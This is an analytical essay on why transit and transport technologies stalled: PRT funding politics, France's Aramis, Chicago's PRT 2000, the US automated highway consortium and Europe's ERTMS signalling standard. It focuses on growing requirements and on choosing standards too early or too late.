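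Rail's promoters did have a motive to weaken PRT. In September 1973 Denver's voters approved a sales tax that, according to Anderson, they expected to pay for PRT. In April 1974 Minnesota's legislature ordered the transit commission for Minneapolis and St Paul to plan a PRT system, although the commission wanted an elevated railway. The commission received bids from the Aerospace Corporation and from DeLeuw Cather, the consulting firm that had designed BART. It chose DeLeuw Cather, which planned 20-passenger vehicles on guideways ten feet wide. The economics were poor, and the plan was abandoned. Anderson is not a neutral source, because he had recommended the losing bidder's design, but a commission that preferred rail did give the PRT plan to a firm known for rail. This shows how established interests could weaken PRT without lobbying Washington.

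Like the rail firms, Boeing, Rohr and Otis had something to lose if a small-car programme succeeded, because by 1975 all three had UMTA contracts for preliminary work on the 12-passenger system.

A second account, Catherine Burke's *Innovation and Public Policy* (1979), uses interviews with the main figures and public documents to examine how politics affected PRT. Burke was a professor of public administration at the University of Southern California and was not selling a system. Anderson cites her book on the conflict between the old and new technologies and on the Denver plan. Her book is a better-grounded source for the general conflict than his own recollections, but evidence of a general conflict does not establish who pressed UMTA in the summer of 1974.

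A simpler explanation is that the money ran out. UMTA's spending on new systems and automation fell from $23.4 million in fiscal 1974 to an estimated $7.9 million in fiscal 1975, which began in July 1974. Morgantown had taken between 30 and nearly 70 percent of the new-systems budget each year, so its overruns left less for everything else. PRT's merits were also in doubt. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1975 that PRT's economics were too unclear to analyse properly. It could not find a clear need even for the three-second headways of the 12-passenger system, let alone for the much shorter ones of high-capacity PRT. With so little money left, an official could have dropped the programme without being lobbied. Lobbying may have made the choice easier, but Anderson has not shown that it was decisive.

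### Cabtrack and Cabinentaxi

Britain's Cabtrack is a poor example of a project ended by a new minister. Anderson heard that the minister learned of the project from the newspapers in early 1972, before his staff had briefed him, and reacted so strongly against it that he refused any extension. But Peter Walker had run the Department of the Environment since late 1970 and stayed until November 1972. At most, a government that had inherited the project let it continue for about a year and a half and then declined to pay for the next stage.

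There were other reasons to stop at that point. The budget for taking the project to a test track was only £250,000, and a real network would have cost tens of millions. In May 1971 the Architects' Journal had published a study of how the tracks would fit into part of London, so the public could judge what they would look like. The engineers were confident that they could run cabs 0.6 seconds apart, but that would not have reassured a minister who objected to tracks above the street.

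In West Germany, the planned Cabinentaxi line in Hamburg lost its federal money when an economic crisis forced deep spending cuts. The government had not changed, as Helmut Schmidt was chancellor before and after the 1980 election. The research ministry had supported Cabinentaxi for a decade and paid half the costs of the two firms involved, which demonstrated the system to the minister in 1974. Anderson regrets the loss of the line because it could have proved that PRT works. But Hamburg was going to get the 12-passenger version, so the line would have shown that a system closer to Morgantown's works.

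A ministry that has to cut spending quickly will find it easier to cancel a line with no passengers than one people use every day, so a cancellation during a budget crisis doesn't reliably show that a project lacked merit. But a crisis also forces officials to decide what they value least, and neither Hamburg nor the manufacturers went on to build the line with their own money. The cancellation could mean that the project was sound but lacked defenders, or that nobody wanted it at its full price.

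### Why Morgantown survived

In 1974 Herringer was responsible for both American projects. He had announced high-capacity PRT himself, and he was prepared to demolish Morgantown. By the end of the year Morgantown had secured its funding and high-capacity PRT had been dropped. High-capacity PRT had got no further than a request for bids that UMTA never issued, while Morgantown had two miles of guideway, a university that expected a working system, and a senator with influence over UMTA's budget. Removing Morgantown would have cost at least $7 million and embarrassed everyone involved.

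Volpe's election deadline made Morgantown more expensive than it had to be, but it is also one reason there was a guideway to defend. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that UMTA's less hurried research had achieved no more than Morgantown had, and that without the artificial urgency the agency might not have built even that much.

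## Requirements that grew until the system lost its purpose

Haste made Morgantown more expensive, but Aramis, the French personal rapid transit (PRT) project, had 17 years. In that time its engineers and sponsors turned a network of four-seat cars running non-stop into something close to a small metro. Each change had a sensible reason, but the final system cost too much for the number of people it could carry, and the sponsors abandoned it. In the 1990s, Chicago's PRT 2000 project also grew until it cost about as much as the light rail it was meant to undercut.

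### Trains that did not touch

Matra, a French maker of weapons and automatic equipment that wanted to enter new markets, bought the patents for Aramis in 1970 and tested cars at Orly airport in 1973. The central idea was electronic coupling, in which cars would run close together like the carriages of a train but without a physical link, each adjusting its own speed to follow the one ahead. At a junction, cars bound for different places would steer themselves onto different tracks, and the rest would close up into new trains. Passengers could cross a branching network without changing trains, and the cars could be as light as automobiles because none had to bear the weight of a whole train.

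Latour's *Etnografía de un caso de «alta tecnología»* (1994), the Spanish version of an article about the project, explains that this was difficult because the early plan had at least 2,200 cars, and no computer could steer them all from one place. Each car therefore needed equipment to work out where it was, where it was going, how far it was from its neighbours and when to open its doors.

The engineers changed the plan several times, in an order that Fabric of Paris' *Transport that never was* sets out. Originally, cars for up to four people would leave stations on sidings and travel at about 50 kilometres an hour without stopping. Because passing cars would not have to stop, planners could put the stations only 300 metres apart. But a car that gains speed at 1 metre per second per second, roughly as a metro train does, needs almost 100 metres to reach 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres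 per second):

distance = speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration) = 13.9² ÷ 2 ≈ 96 metres

A vehicle needs as much distance to stop as to speed up. Vehicles had to do both on the sidings, which would take about 190 of every 300 metres, not counting platforms and junctions. The city would therefore have had to build almost a second track along the whole route. In 1974, the year the transport ministry and the RATP (the Paris transit authority) joined the project, the planners moved some stations to the main line, where every vehicle would stop.

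The Aramis team also decided to run to a timetable at rush hour, as Morgantown's operators do. If passengers choose their destinations freely at busy times, cars pile up where people are going and run short where they are coming from. Since most cars would be making the same trips together, there was little reason to keep them small, and in 1977 the designers enlarged them to ten seats. They also moved all the remaining stations to the main line, because mixing stations on and off the line had proved too complicated. Fabric of Paris says the cars grew to 20 seats in 1981. The 1987 specification that Latour quotes has ten-seat cars joined mechanically in pairs, so the 20 probably refers to a pair.

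Passengers had now lost the non-stop journey. If the stations had stayed 300 metres apart, Aramis would have stopped more often than line 4 of the Paris metro, where stations are on average 431 metres apart and trains average 21 kilometres an hour. Passengers were still promised frequent service on every branch without a change of train.

By then Matra preferred VAL, the driverless metro it had built for Lille, and wanted to drop Aramis. But in 1984 it signed an agreement with the RATP, the transport ministry and the Île-de-France region to develop a whole Aramis network in southern Paris by 1992. The network would use 9.5 kilometres of the Petite Ceinture, a disused railway round the city, and a test track opened on a short stretch of it in 1986. The sponsors ended the project in late 1987, after spending about half a billion francs.

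### Four partners and four different systems

In 1987 the RATP commissioned the French sociologist Bruno Latour to find out why Aramis had failed, according to *Aramis* (2022), a tribute from his research centre, the Centre de sociologie de l'innovation. He spent a year on the study, carried out about fifty interviews and turned the result into a book written partly as a detective story, *Aramis, or, The love of technology* (Latour, 1996). He found that the partners all supported Aramis but wanted it to be different things, and he did not identify a culprit.

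| Partner | Reason for supporting Aramis | What the partner wanted it to be |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Paris | It would bring the Petite Ceinture back into use and quiet complaints from southern Paris | A line with something like a metro's capacity |
| Metro drivers' union | It did not seem to threaten drivers' jobs | Nothing that resembled an automatic metro |
| RATP engineers | It could win back the technical lead they had lost to Matra at Lille | As different from VAL as possible |
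| Matra | It had signed a contract | As close to VAL as the RATP would allow |

To keep the mayor's support, the project's managers lengthened the cars and raised the planned flow to 10,000 passengers an hour and later to 14,000. At 14,000 an hour, with every seat full, a 20-seat pair has to pass every five seconds, while the original four-seat cars would have had to pass every second. But a line along the Petite Ceinture had little use for cars that separate at junctions, and without that feature Aramis would have been an inferior VAL. So the managers added junctions that no ordinary metro could handle. The software now had to run a busy metro line and a branching network at once. Latour reports that the prototypes were so full of computers that there was hardly room for passengers, and that each car cost as much as a satellite. He is exaggerating for effect, but the cars were clearly becoming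 more complex and expensive. When Matra's engineers suggested a simpler hybrid called "Araval", the RATP insisted on Aramis.

The mayor's support was not firm even on these terms. He would have been just as satisfied with a small VAL, and he lost interest in the Petite Ceinture when commuters began to complain more loudly about overcrowding on a suburban railway line.

Fabric of Paris concludes that Aramis collapsed under too many compromises. Latour argues nearly the opposite, that the engineers kept the basic specification unchanged for fifteen years, while the same firm's engineers at Lille renegotiated theirs whenever the main parties' interests shifted. Read literally, this contradicts his own account of longer cars and higher flows. But the two verdicts are compatible if they apply to different parts of the system. The partners repeatedly changed the seats, stations and capacity but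 never gave up electronic coupling. Their changes removed most of the benefits that had justified the coupling, yet they kept paying for it.

In the book, as Fabric of Paris summarises it, everyone involved had private doubts about Aramis, but nobody stopped the project sooner because each person believed that the others wanted it and did not want to be the first to object. This is plausible, because people who keep working despite their doubts look to their colleagues like people who have none. But the interviews took place as the project was ending or afterwards, when people may have remembered more doubt than they had felt at the time.

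### Can anyone say what killed Aramis?

When Latour asked whether Aramis had been technically feasible, he got at least twenty answers. Some said it was ready for official approval. Others said it was ready but too expensive to manufacture, or that it would have been cheap enough if politicians had ordered it in bulk. Some blamed Matra for putting its effort into VAL, and others blamed the RATP for imposing specifications that no experimental prototype could meet. One answer was that a simplified version would have worked in a smaller city such as Montpellier, and another was that the prototype could never work with more than three cars. Many interviewees said that the specifications described a false innovation, one that contradicted itself and could not work.

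He treats these as twenty different Aramises and argues that nobody can sort the causes of the failure into technical and social ones. In his account, the partners could not agree on what the system should do because its technical problems were too hard for any partner to stay interested until they were solved. But the problems were that hard partly because the design had to satisfy partners who wanted incompatible things. The length of the cars, for example, was both an engineering decision and a condition of the mayor's support. Latour also refuses to explain VAL's success by its efficiency, because he thinks a system becomes efficient as a result of people committing to it, so its efficiency cannot explain why they committed.

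In their largely admiring review, *X-morphising* (1999), the geographers Laurier and Philo object to how Latour handles the evidence. They compare him to an expert lawyer who has rehearsed his clients, so that all the testimony supports his version and readers can hardly interpret it any other way. They ask whether safety tests, costings and data on the motors would have been better than the monologues he writes for the train. They also criticise him for treating people and machines as equivalent agents.

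The question about safety tests and costings is the most damaging one, because somebody could have checked some of the twenty answers. The test track records should have helped to show whether the prototype was ready for approval or unable to work with more than three cars, and a government deciding whether to pay for a similar system would need to know. Setting the answers side by side without checking them is evasive, even if it describes the confusion inside the project well. The answers are also opinions about why the project failed, so they do not show that the partners wanted twenty different systems in 1984. The partners' conflicting reasons for supporting the project are better evidence that they disagreed.

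Aramis is an uncertain case of institutional failure. The partners' demands clearly made it harder to build, but nobody knows whether a version with fewer demands would have worked in Paris.

### PRT 2000 at Rosemont

In Chicago the original specification is easier to compare with what the engineers built. The Regional Transportation Authority (RTA), which oversees the area's transit agencies, announced its PRT project in April 1990. The suburbs' share of the region's jobs had grown from 20 percent in 1950 to almost 60 percent by 1990, and more than half of all workers commuted between suburbs, which buses and trains serve badly. Ahlheim, a member of the authority's staff, describes the early decisions in a paper in *Personal Rapid Transit*. The staff had visited Morgantown and learned the consequences of its 22-month rush, so they split the project into a design phase, a test phase and a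 public line of two to four miles. After each phase the authority would decide whether to spend more.

The staff wanted cars for two to five seated passengers, all stations on sidings, waits of three minutes or less and access for disabled passengers. They also wanted the system to be able to carry goods. They had so little idea of the cost that they asked the suburbs bidding for the line to draw up plans for three different lengths.

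Two teams received $1.5 million each to produce designs, and the authority chose Taxi 2000. Anderson's *Evolution of Personal Rapid Transit* (2009) is the inventor's account of what happened next. In October 1993 Raytheon, a maker of radars and missiles, signed the contract to build and test the system. In *Raytheon's PRT 2000 (TM) Personal Rapid Transit System Project*, two of its engineers, Tauber and Fergione, explained that the whole design followed from small cars. Small cars need only a light guideway. They also make non-stop trips practical, which shortens each trip and so reduces the number of cars the operator needs. The engineers expected the system to cost far less than rail and even to run at a profit.

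Testing began in 1996 on a loop of about 650 metres in Massachusetts. Samuel's trade magazine report *Personal Rapid Transit* (1996) gives the dimensions of the cars.

| | Original Taxi 2000 design | Raytheon's PRT 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Up to 3, on one bench | 4, two of them folding |
| Empty weight | About 700 kg | Just over 2 tons |
| Motors | Linear induction motors | Two ordinary electric motors |
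| Guideway | Small and light | Twice as wide and twice as deep, according to Anderson |

The RTA told Samuel that one reason for the increase was that a passenger in a wheelchair needed room to enter and turn round. According to *The Raytheon Legacy* (2002), a page by the PRT supporters Get On Board!PRT, the first plan was for wheelchair users to ride sideways. Disability activists demanded that they face forward like everybody else, and Raytheon lengthened the cars. The longer cars were heavier and needed a stronger guideway. Raytheon's officials also said, in Samuel's *Raytheon PRT Prospects Dim but not Doomed* (1999), that a longer and wider wheelbase was necessary for a smooth ride and to meet safety standards.

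Anderson blames Raytheon instead. He says the company set aside earlier work, used engineers with no experience of PRT and ignored his protests, and that this quadrupled the cars' weight and more than tripled the cost. He was defending his own design, and Samuel's figures suggest that the weight nearly tripled. But part of his complaint holds up. The RTA had listed access for disabled passengers as a requirement from the beginning, although the demand for forward-facing wheelchairs may have been new. Wheelchair access also doesn't explain the change of motors. PRT 2000 grew partly because outsiders made reasonable demands and partly because Raytheon chose heavier parts.

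The target price seems to have risen as the car grew. Chicago magazine reports that the authority originally intended to pay $10 million to $15 million a mile. In 1996 Samuel reported a hoped-for price of about $14 million a kilometre ($22 million a mile). Three years later Steve Gluck, Raytheon's project manager, told him that the company had originally hoped for less than $30 million a mile and that the cost was now more than $40 million. Raytheon's estimate for the first public line, in the suburb of Rosemont, was $124 million for about 3.5 miles, or $35 million a mile. At the authority's original target, the line would have cost between $35 million and $53 million.

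In August 1998 Raytheon ran the test cars for 16 hours a day on five consecutive days, and everyone involved agreed that they performed as promised. The cars ran five seconds apart, which met the RTA's requirement but not Raytheon's target of 2.5 seconds. At 2.5 seconds, with two people in each car and 40 percent of cars running empty, the company expected to carry about 1,730 passengers an hour. At five seconds, the same assumptions give about 860. Gluck maintained that PRT 2000 still did more than light rail for about the same money, but the RTA had wanted something much cheaper.

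The RTA would have had to find $70 million of the $124 million. Late in 1998 its chairman, Thomas McCracken, told associates that he did not have the votes for more money, and the board shelved the public line. Rosemont offered land, stations and the cost of moving pipes and cables, but refused to take on any operating risk. Rosemont's chief engineer, Chris Burke, told Samuel that only Raytheon knew how strong the structure was and how reliable the software would be. Officials in Amsterdam and at Seattle-Tacoma airport were interested but would not go first. In October 1999 Raytheon, which was losing money in other businesses, gave up transit, and the project formally ended in 2000. By then Raytheon had spent $45 million of its own money, and the RTA had spent between $21 million and $22.5 million.

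The higher price was only one of the reasons PRT 2000 ended. Rosemont's worry about maintenance would have applied to a cheaper system too, and a richer company might have waited longer for a customer. But as the system grew, its price rose from $12 million to $35 million a mile, which eliminated the large saving that was a suburb's main reason to risk an unproven system.

### How the requirements accumulate

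The two projects suggest a mechanism with five steps.

1. A project depends on several partners, and any of them can badly damage it by leaving.
2. Each partner sets a condition for staying, such as more capacity or room for a wheelchair, and each condition is reasonable by itself.
3. The managers accept the condition, because losing a partner now seems worse than a somewhat higher cost later.
4. The conditions add to one another's cost. A longer car needs a heavier guideway, and a busy line with junctions needs more complicated software than either a busy line or a set of junctions.
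5. Nobody has the job of refusing a condition for the sake of the original purpose, so the growth continues until the system has no advantage over a conventional one, and then the partners leave.

Sensible partners can add requirements until a shared system loses its purpose. Suppose four partners split all costs equally, and the basic system would leave each of them 3 better off. Each then asks for an extra feature that costs 12 and is worth 8 to that partner and nothing to the others. The partner who asks pays only 3 of the 12.

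gain from asking = 8 − (12 ÷ 4) = 5

If all four ask, each receives a feature worth 8 and pays 12 for the four features together.

each partner's final position = 3 + 8 − 12 = −1

Every partner now does better by leaving, although the basic system would have suited them all. If a partner had to pay the full 12 for each feature it requested, nobody would request one. Consensus decision-making, which the automated highway consortium of the 1990s also used, makes the problem worse because every member's condition becomes hard to refuse.

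Dividing the Chicago project into phases was part of the remedy, because the RTA board could refuse the next phase and did so before it had paid for a public line. In Paris, by contrast, the 1984 agreement committed the partners to a whole network before the test track existed. But the Chicago board voted on whether to continue, and the larger car was already running by the time the board had a price to consider. Anderson objected while there was still time to change the design, but he had licensed it to Raytheon and had no power to stop the larger car.

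Growing requirements do not always ruin a system. VAL began as a small loop for a new town and became a metro for all of Lille, so its engineers had to redesign the cars to run in both directions. The new requirement brought a much larger market, and the engineers were not attached to a feature that conflicted with it.

The example with four partners also assumes that the basic system would have benefited everyone. That is in doubt for PRT, which some transport engineers think could never have paid for itself at any size. If they are right, the project could get sponsors only by accepting the added requirements, and somebody with the power to refuse them in 1977 would have ended Aramis ten years earlier, before anyone had paid for the test track.

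## Agreeing on one standard: automated highways and train control

Aramis and PRT 2000 each had one group of sponsors, who could in principle settle the design among themselves. Roads and railways have far more owners. A car from any manufacturer has to work on the roads of fifty states, and a locomotive that hauls containers from Rotterdam to Milan has to work with the signals of several national railways. The owners usually make their equipment compatible by agreeing on a standard, a published specification that every supplier builds to.

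### Too early and too late

Standards can be set too early or too late. If standard setters fix a design before anyone understands the technology, every owner may end up with an inferior system that gets harder to replace each year. If they agree late, or in loose terms, suppliers sell incompatible versions that owners have to pay to convert. UMTA made an extreme form of the late error by never publishing criteria for automated guideway transit. Officials who write technical standards for AI face the same timing problem.

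A small example shows the tradeoff between choosing a standard too early and choosing it too late. Suppose three designs are equally likely to be the best, and choosing a wrong one would cost 90 over the life of the system. Each year of trials improves the odds of choosing the best design, but owners also buy another year's worth of incompatible equipment, which will cost 10 to convert.

| When they choose | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected loss from it | Conversion cost | Total |
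|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 in 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| After one year | 1 in 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| After two years | 1 in 4 | 22.5 | 20 | 42.5 |

In this case they should wait one year. If nobody were buying the equipment yet, there would be nothing to convert, and a second year of trials would also be worthwhile. American highway officials were in that position in the 1990s, because no manufacturer sold a car that could drive itself. European railways, however, were buying signals and locomotives that would last about 30 years, so every year without a firm standard added to the cost of converting them.

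### Seven years to choose a highway

General Motors exhibited driverless cars at the New York World's Fair in 1939. In the late 1970s it used federal money to look for the best automated highway design, until the funding stopped in 1980. Congress revived the idea in its 1991 transport act, which directed the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle. The goal was to have the first automated road or test track in operation by 1997.

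The main account of what followed is the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a review by 15 outside experts. According to the review, the Department of Transportation went well beyond what Congress had asked for. It decided to choose one preferred system by 2002 as the basis for all later automated highways. It first paid for a year of preliminary studies. None of the study teams questioned the plan, and several organisations on those teams later joined the consortium that carried it out.

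The National Automated Highway System Consortium began work in October 1994. Its nine core members were General Motors, the electronics companies Delco and Hughes, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, the engineering firms Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, California's transport department, Carnegie Mellon University and a highway research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. The government agreed to pay up to 80 percent of the cost and budgeted about $20 million a year for seven years.

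In August 1997 the consortium gave the public rides on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes near San Diego. Eight Buicks drove in close formation, following thousands of magnets set into the road. Cars from Ohio State University followed radar-reflective tape, and other teams showed vehicles that relied mainly on their own sensors. Jim Rillings, the consortium's programme manager, said in Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road* that almost everything had worked well, but that camera systems were not yet as reliable as magnets.

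The consortium planned to choose a system by 2000. On the evidence from San Diego, it would probably have favoured magnets in the road. Today's driverless cars use onboard sensors and computers instead, so a national network of magnetic lanes might by now be expensive and obsolete. The comparison is a little unfair, because the consortium wanted to fit more cars into each lane, which driverless taxis in ordinary traffic do not attempt. But it shows how quickly the evidence behind an early choice can go out of date.

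Rillings himself expected the consortium to end up with a "basket of options" for each region to choose from. He also wanted a truck equipped in New York to be able to use an automated road in California. The two aims conflict unless every truck carries equipment for every option, an expensive arrangement that was already in use on European locomotives.

### The dedicated lane

Analysts at the consortium used computer models to estimate how many vehicles an hour one lane could carry.

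| Arrangement | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 2,200 |
| Automated cars travelling singly in their own lanes | 1,500 to 5,000 |
| Automated cars in close-packed groups in their own lanes | 2,300 to 11,000 |
| Automated cars mixed with ordinary traffic | Little gain over ordinary driving |

At 11,000 vehicles an hour, about three cars pass each second. The real flow would be lower, because the analysts left out trucks and assumed that no vehicles joined or left the road.

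These results put the consortium in a difficult position, because automated cars needed their own lanes to relieve congestion and many state and local officials doubted they could provide those lanes. By the consortium's estimate, a new automated lane would cost about as much as a car-pool lane. Officials would also have to defend giving road space to the few people who could afford the equipment. Letting automated cars mix with ordinary traffic would avoid that objection but lose most of the extra capacity. The consortium was reluctant to drop the mixed option even though its own analysis counted against it.

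Drivers and officials also had reason to wait for each other. *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems* (Cheon, 2003) explains that drivers would not pay for the equipment if only one or two roads had lanes for it, and officials could not justify the lanes until enough drivers had the equipment. Some researchers wanted to convert at least one lane of a region's highways and start with buses and government vehicles. Others wanted manufacturers to sell simpler driver aids first and let automation grow from there.

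Even officials who could find the lanes faced other objections.

- **Liability.** After most crashes, drivers or their insurers sue one another, because driver error is the usual cause. If the system is driving, the people who designed, built and operate it are more likely to be sued. Carmakers, their suppliers and insurers doubted that anyone had studied this enough to justify early deployment.
- **Emissions.** A study for the consortium estimated that cars in close formation would use up to 25 percent less fuel per mile. But faster roads encourage people to drive more and live further out. A 25 percent saving disappears once people drive a third more miles, and the consortium did not report an estimate of the total.
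- **Safety.** Planners saw automation mainly as a remedy for congested urban motorways, which carried nearly 15 percent of the country's traffic but had only 5 percent of its fatal crashes. One preliminary study estimated that automation would prevent between 26 and 85 percent of crashes on those roads. If the same range applies to fatal crashes, it would have prevented between 1 and 4 percent of the national total.

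The safety figures are particularly damaging to the case for automated highways, because they suggest that the government could save more lives by helping drivers on ordinary roads. At a workshop in Minneapolis in September 1996, the consortium asked participants to compare possible designs, but they were more interested in discussing whether automated highways were worth having.

### Three findings

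In late 1996 the Department of Transportation began shifting its attention to warning systems and other aids that manufacturers could sell within a decade. It asked the Transportation Research Board for a review the following year. Federal funding had fallen short in two of the consortium's first three years, and when the 1991 act expired in late 1997, it received only a temporary extension. In December 1997, before the reviewers had finished, the department told the consortium that it would withdraw all support by the end of September 1998. The reviewers agreed with the decision.

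The consortium could not have finished its task, because choosing a national design in seven years meant settling technical, legal, environmental and political questions that nobody had yet answered. The department had hoped to speed this up by building enthusiasm, and the San Diego event accounted for about 15 percent of the consortium's spending over three years. According to the reviewers, the organisers designed the event more to display the technology than to assess it.

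Another was a conflicting mandate, in which one body must both promote a technology and judge it. The department told the consortium to evaluate automated highways objectively and also to win support for them. The reviewers found that the consortium's reports emphasised favourable results. For example, the consortium reported that land-use experts at a workshop had concluded that automated highways would have little effect on where people live, but the reviewers found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report. The department had a similar conflict, because it funded and oversaw the consortium while also being a member of it.

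The reviewers also blamed the consensus rules that the department had imposed. Membership was fixed and the budget was already divided among the members, so any change of direction needed the agreement of organisations that might lose work as a result. When the department announced its new priorities in early 1997, the consortium responded slowly. By the summer it had postponed its choice of a national system and was proposing automated snowploughs, truck convoys and buses that could dock precisely at the kerb.

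The reviewers were not fully independent. The department commissioned them, and they endorsed a decision it had already made, though they also criticised it for arrangements it had designed. They worked for only seven months and did not examine the consortium's technical work in detail. Cheon's paper repeats most of their findings and relies heavily on their report, so it adds little independent support.

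The reviewers thought that no reorganisation of the consortium would have made its mission more achievable. The conflicting mandate and the consensus rules explain why the consortium was slow to recognise the problem, but not why the country failed to get automated highways. The lack of agreement may simply have reflected that people did not want to pay for them.

The department moved its money to the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, which supported collision warnings, blind-spot sensors and cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Manufacturers could sell these aids without waiting for a national standard, because a blind-spot sensor works on any road, even if no other car has one.

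### One signalling system for Europe

Train control cannot spread one buyer at a time. European countries had developed about 30 incompatible signalling systems, and a locomotive that crossed borders had to carry equipment for each system on its route. In 1989 the rail industry and the European Commission began work on a replacement, the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS).

Devices fixed to the track store information such as position, gradient and speed limit. A computer on the train reads them, supervises the train's speed and shows the driver the permitted speed in the cab. On more advanced lines, the train and the control centre also exchange information by radio. The system works only if both the track and the train have the equipment, and different organisations usually pay for each. National infrastructure managers own the track, while passenger, freight and leasing companies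 own the trains.

Suppose the equipment costs the track owner and the train owner 3 each, and each gains 5 if both have it and nothing otherwise. Each cell gives the track owner's result first.

| | Train owner equips | Train owner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Track owner equips** | +2, +2 | −3, 0 |
| **Track owner waits** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

With train control, both sides will install the equipment if each is sure that the other will, but if either has doubts, both may wait indefinitely. A deadline that everyone trusts could therefore be enough to start installation without a subsidy. This differs from the first-buyer problem that held back personal rapid transit, where the first city lost money even if it was certain that others would follow.

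A deadline is not enough if some owners do not need the system. Suppose the train owner gains only 2 from it, perhaps because its trains are slow and never leave the country. It then loses 1 by equipping, even if the track owner equips too. Together they still gain 1, so both would be better off if the track owner paid the train owner slightly more than 1, but someone has to arrange the payment.

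Both problems appear in the European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017). The EU's auditors visited six countries and found that hardly anyone in the industry disputed the idea of a single system, but many owners were reluctant to invest. Each owner had to pay immediately, while the benefits went mainly to the railways as a whole and would generally appear only in the long run. The European Rail Freight Association made the same complaint in *Cost challenge must be addressed as a priority* (2017). Its members have an interest in asking for public money, but freight trains need to go only about 100 kilometres an hour, so they gain little from a system that allows high speeds.

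National circumstances differed just as much. Denmark's signals were nearly worn out, and it decided to replace them with ERTMS across the state network. Germany had two systems that worked well, an older one covering 32,000 kilometres of ordinary track and a high-speed one that would last until about 2030. It planned to equip only 60 percent of its share of the main European corridors with ERTMS by 2030, the EU's deadline for completing them.

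As long as a country keeps its old signals in use, train owners have to pay for the new ERTMS equipment and still maintain the old. In 2017 the auditors found that the EU had set no deadline for switching off any national system.

### A standard with many versions

The EU made both errors with ERTMS. It made the system compulsory for new high-speed lines in 1996 and made detailed specifications binding in 2002, before the design was stable. Officials then revised the specifications every two years on average. Countries that had started early had to upgrade, and suppliers adapted the equipment for each national customer. By 2017 no on-board unit worked on every line equipped with ERTMS, and trains could encounter incompatible versions even within the Netherlands.

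Two versions, baseline 2.3.0d from 2008 and the later baseline 3, caused particular trouble. Baseline 3 trains should be able to use baseline 2 track, but baseline 2 trains cannot use baseline 3 track. Spain had to upgrade 1,049 of its 1,902 kilometres of ERTMS line and 158 of its 362 equipped vehicles just to bring them up to the 2008 version. In Germany, freight companies had paid between €420,000 and €630,000 to convert each locomotive to baseline 2, and baseline 3 would cost another €270,000 on average.

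Owners who had acted early paid twice, which gave everyone else a good reason to wait. In Poland, owners had bought vehicles with ERTMS but could use it on only 218 of the 3,763 kilometres of the country's main corridors. On the rest, drivers ran with the system switched off.

Suppliers and railways disagree about who is responsible for the variants. Villaro and Voss (2026), presenting the suppliers' view at an industry conference, emphasise customers' special requirements and national rules. *Unlocking the future of ERTMS in Europe* (2026), from the suppliers' association UNIFE, also calls for fewer requirements that apply to only one project. The track owners' association, EIM (2026), complains of sealed "black-box" systems that tie a railway to one supplier for years. But in a separate white paper, EIM (2026) accepts that some of the differences come from operating rules, maintenance practices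 and older network designs, as well as from manufacturers' habit of tailoring products to each contract.

Both sides are probably right, because both gain from tailored systems. A railway that orders one avoids rewriting its operating rules, and the manufacturer that supplies it faces less competition for the next order. Train owners who want to cross from one network to another bear the cost. Neither side has much reason to change unless somebody with authority over both refuses the variants. In 2016 the EU agreed to make its railway agency the authority for the system, with power from 2019 to check track designs before a railway buys them.

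### The bill and the pace

The EU began the programme without an overall cost estimate. The auditors made their own by averaging the budgeted cost per kilometre in Denmark and the Netherlands and applying that average to the rest of Europe.

| | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €2.52 billion | €4.9 billion |
| Length of line | 2,132 km | 2,886 km |
| Cost per km | €1.18 million | €1.70 million |

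At an average of €1.44 million per kilometre, equipping the track on the 51,000 kilometres of main corridors would cost about €73 billion. The auditors' total, which includes the trains, was up to about €80 billion for the corridors by 2030 and €190 billion for the wider network by 2050. EU funding for ERTMS between 2007 and 2020 was about €4 billion, or 5 percent of the corridor total.

The estimate is based on only two countries, and it includes new track-switching equipment, staff training and other work that a railway with worn-out signals would need anyway. The Commission counted only the ERTMS equipment and its installation, and estimated €5 billion to €18 billion for the same track. The gap between the two estimates shows how much of the expense comes from moving a working railway to a new system.

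More recent figures suggest that costs have not fallen as suppliers gained experience. EIM now cites €74 billion to €111 billion. Railway Pro's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU* reports a 2025 study for the Commission by the consultancies EY and Ineco, which found that the average cost of converting an existing vehicle doubled from €450,000 in 2018 to €900,000 in 2022. The auditors had counted 22,000 vehicles to convert and expected the work to cost about €11 billion. At €900,000 each, the same number would cost nearly €20 billion. Design accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a conversion project, and standardisation could save much of that because engineers could reuse one design on many trains.

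Progress has been slow. The EU's 2009 plan called for 10,000 kilometres of equipped line by the end of 2015, but a year after that date railways had equipped only about 4,100 kilometres of the main corridors. The Commission decided to set later deadlines rather than take any country to court. According to the *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026) from ERA, the EU's railway agency, by the end of 2024 railways had installed the train-control part of ERTMS on about 12,400 kilometres of line, or 10 percent of the trans-European network, and on 19 percent of the EU's trains.

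The core of that network, which countries must finish by the end of 2030, was 17 percent complete, with 10,600 kilometres equipped. About 52,000 kilometres remained, so railways would have to equip more than 8,000 in each of the six years left, roughly as much each year as they had managed in the previous eight years combined. The engineering site Trackopedia reports that, on current plans, countries will reach only about half the target. Alberto Mazzola, who heads the association of European railway companies, wrote in a conference presentation, *ERTMS Status and Outlook* (2026), "The 2030 deadline is unachievable." The figures support his claim, though his members would welcome a later date.

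European law now also includes the switch-off dates that the auditors found missing. Countries must retire their old signals by 2040 on the core network, by 2045 on an extended core and by 2050 elsewhere. These dates should help train owners plan, if they believe them. They have already seen the 2015 targets missed without penalty. The plans countries have submitted cover about 9,270 vehicles between 2025 and 2030 but only 645 in the following nine years.

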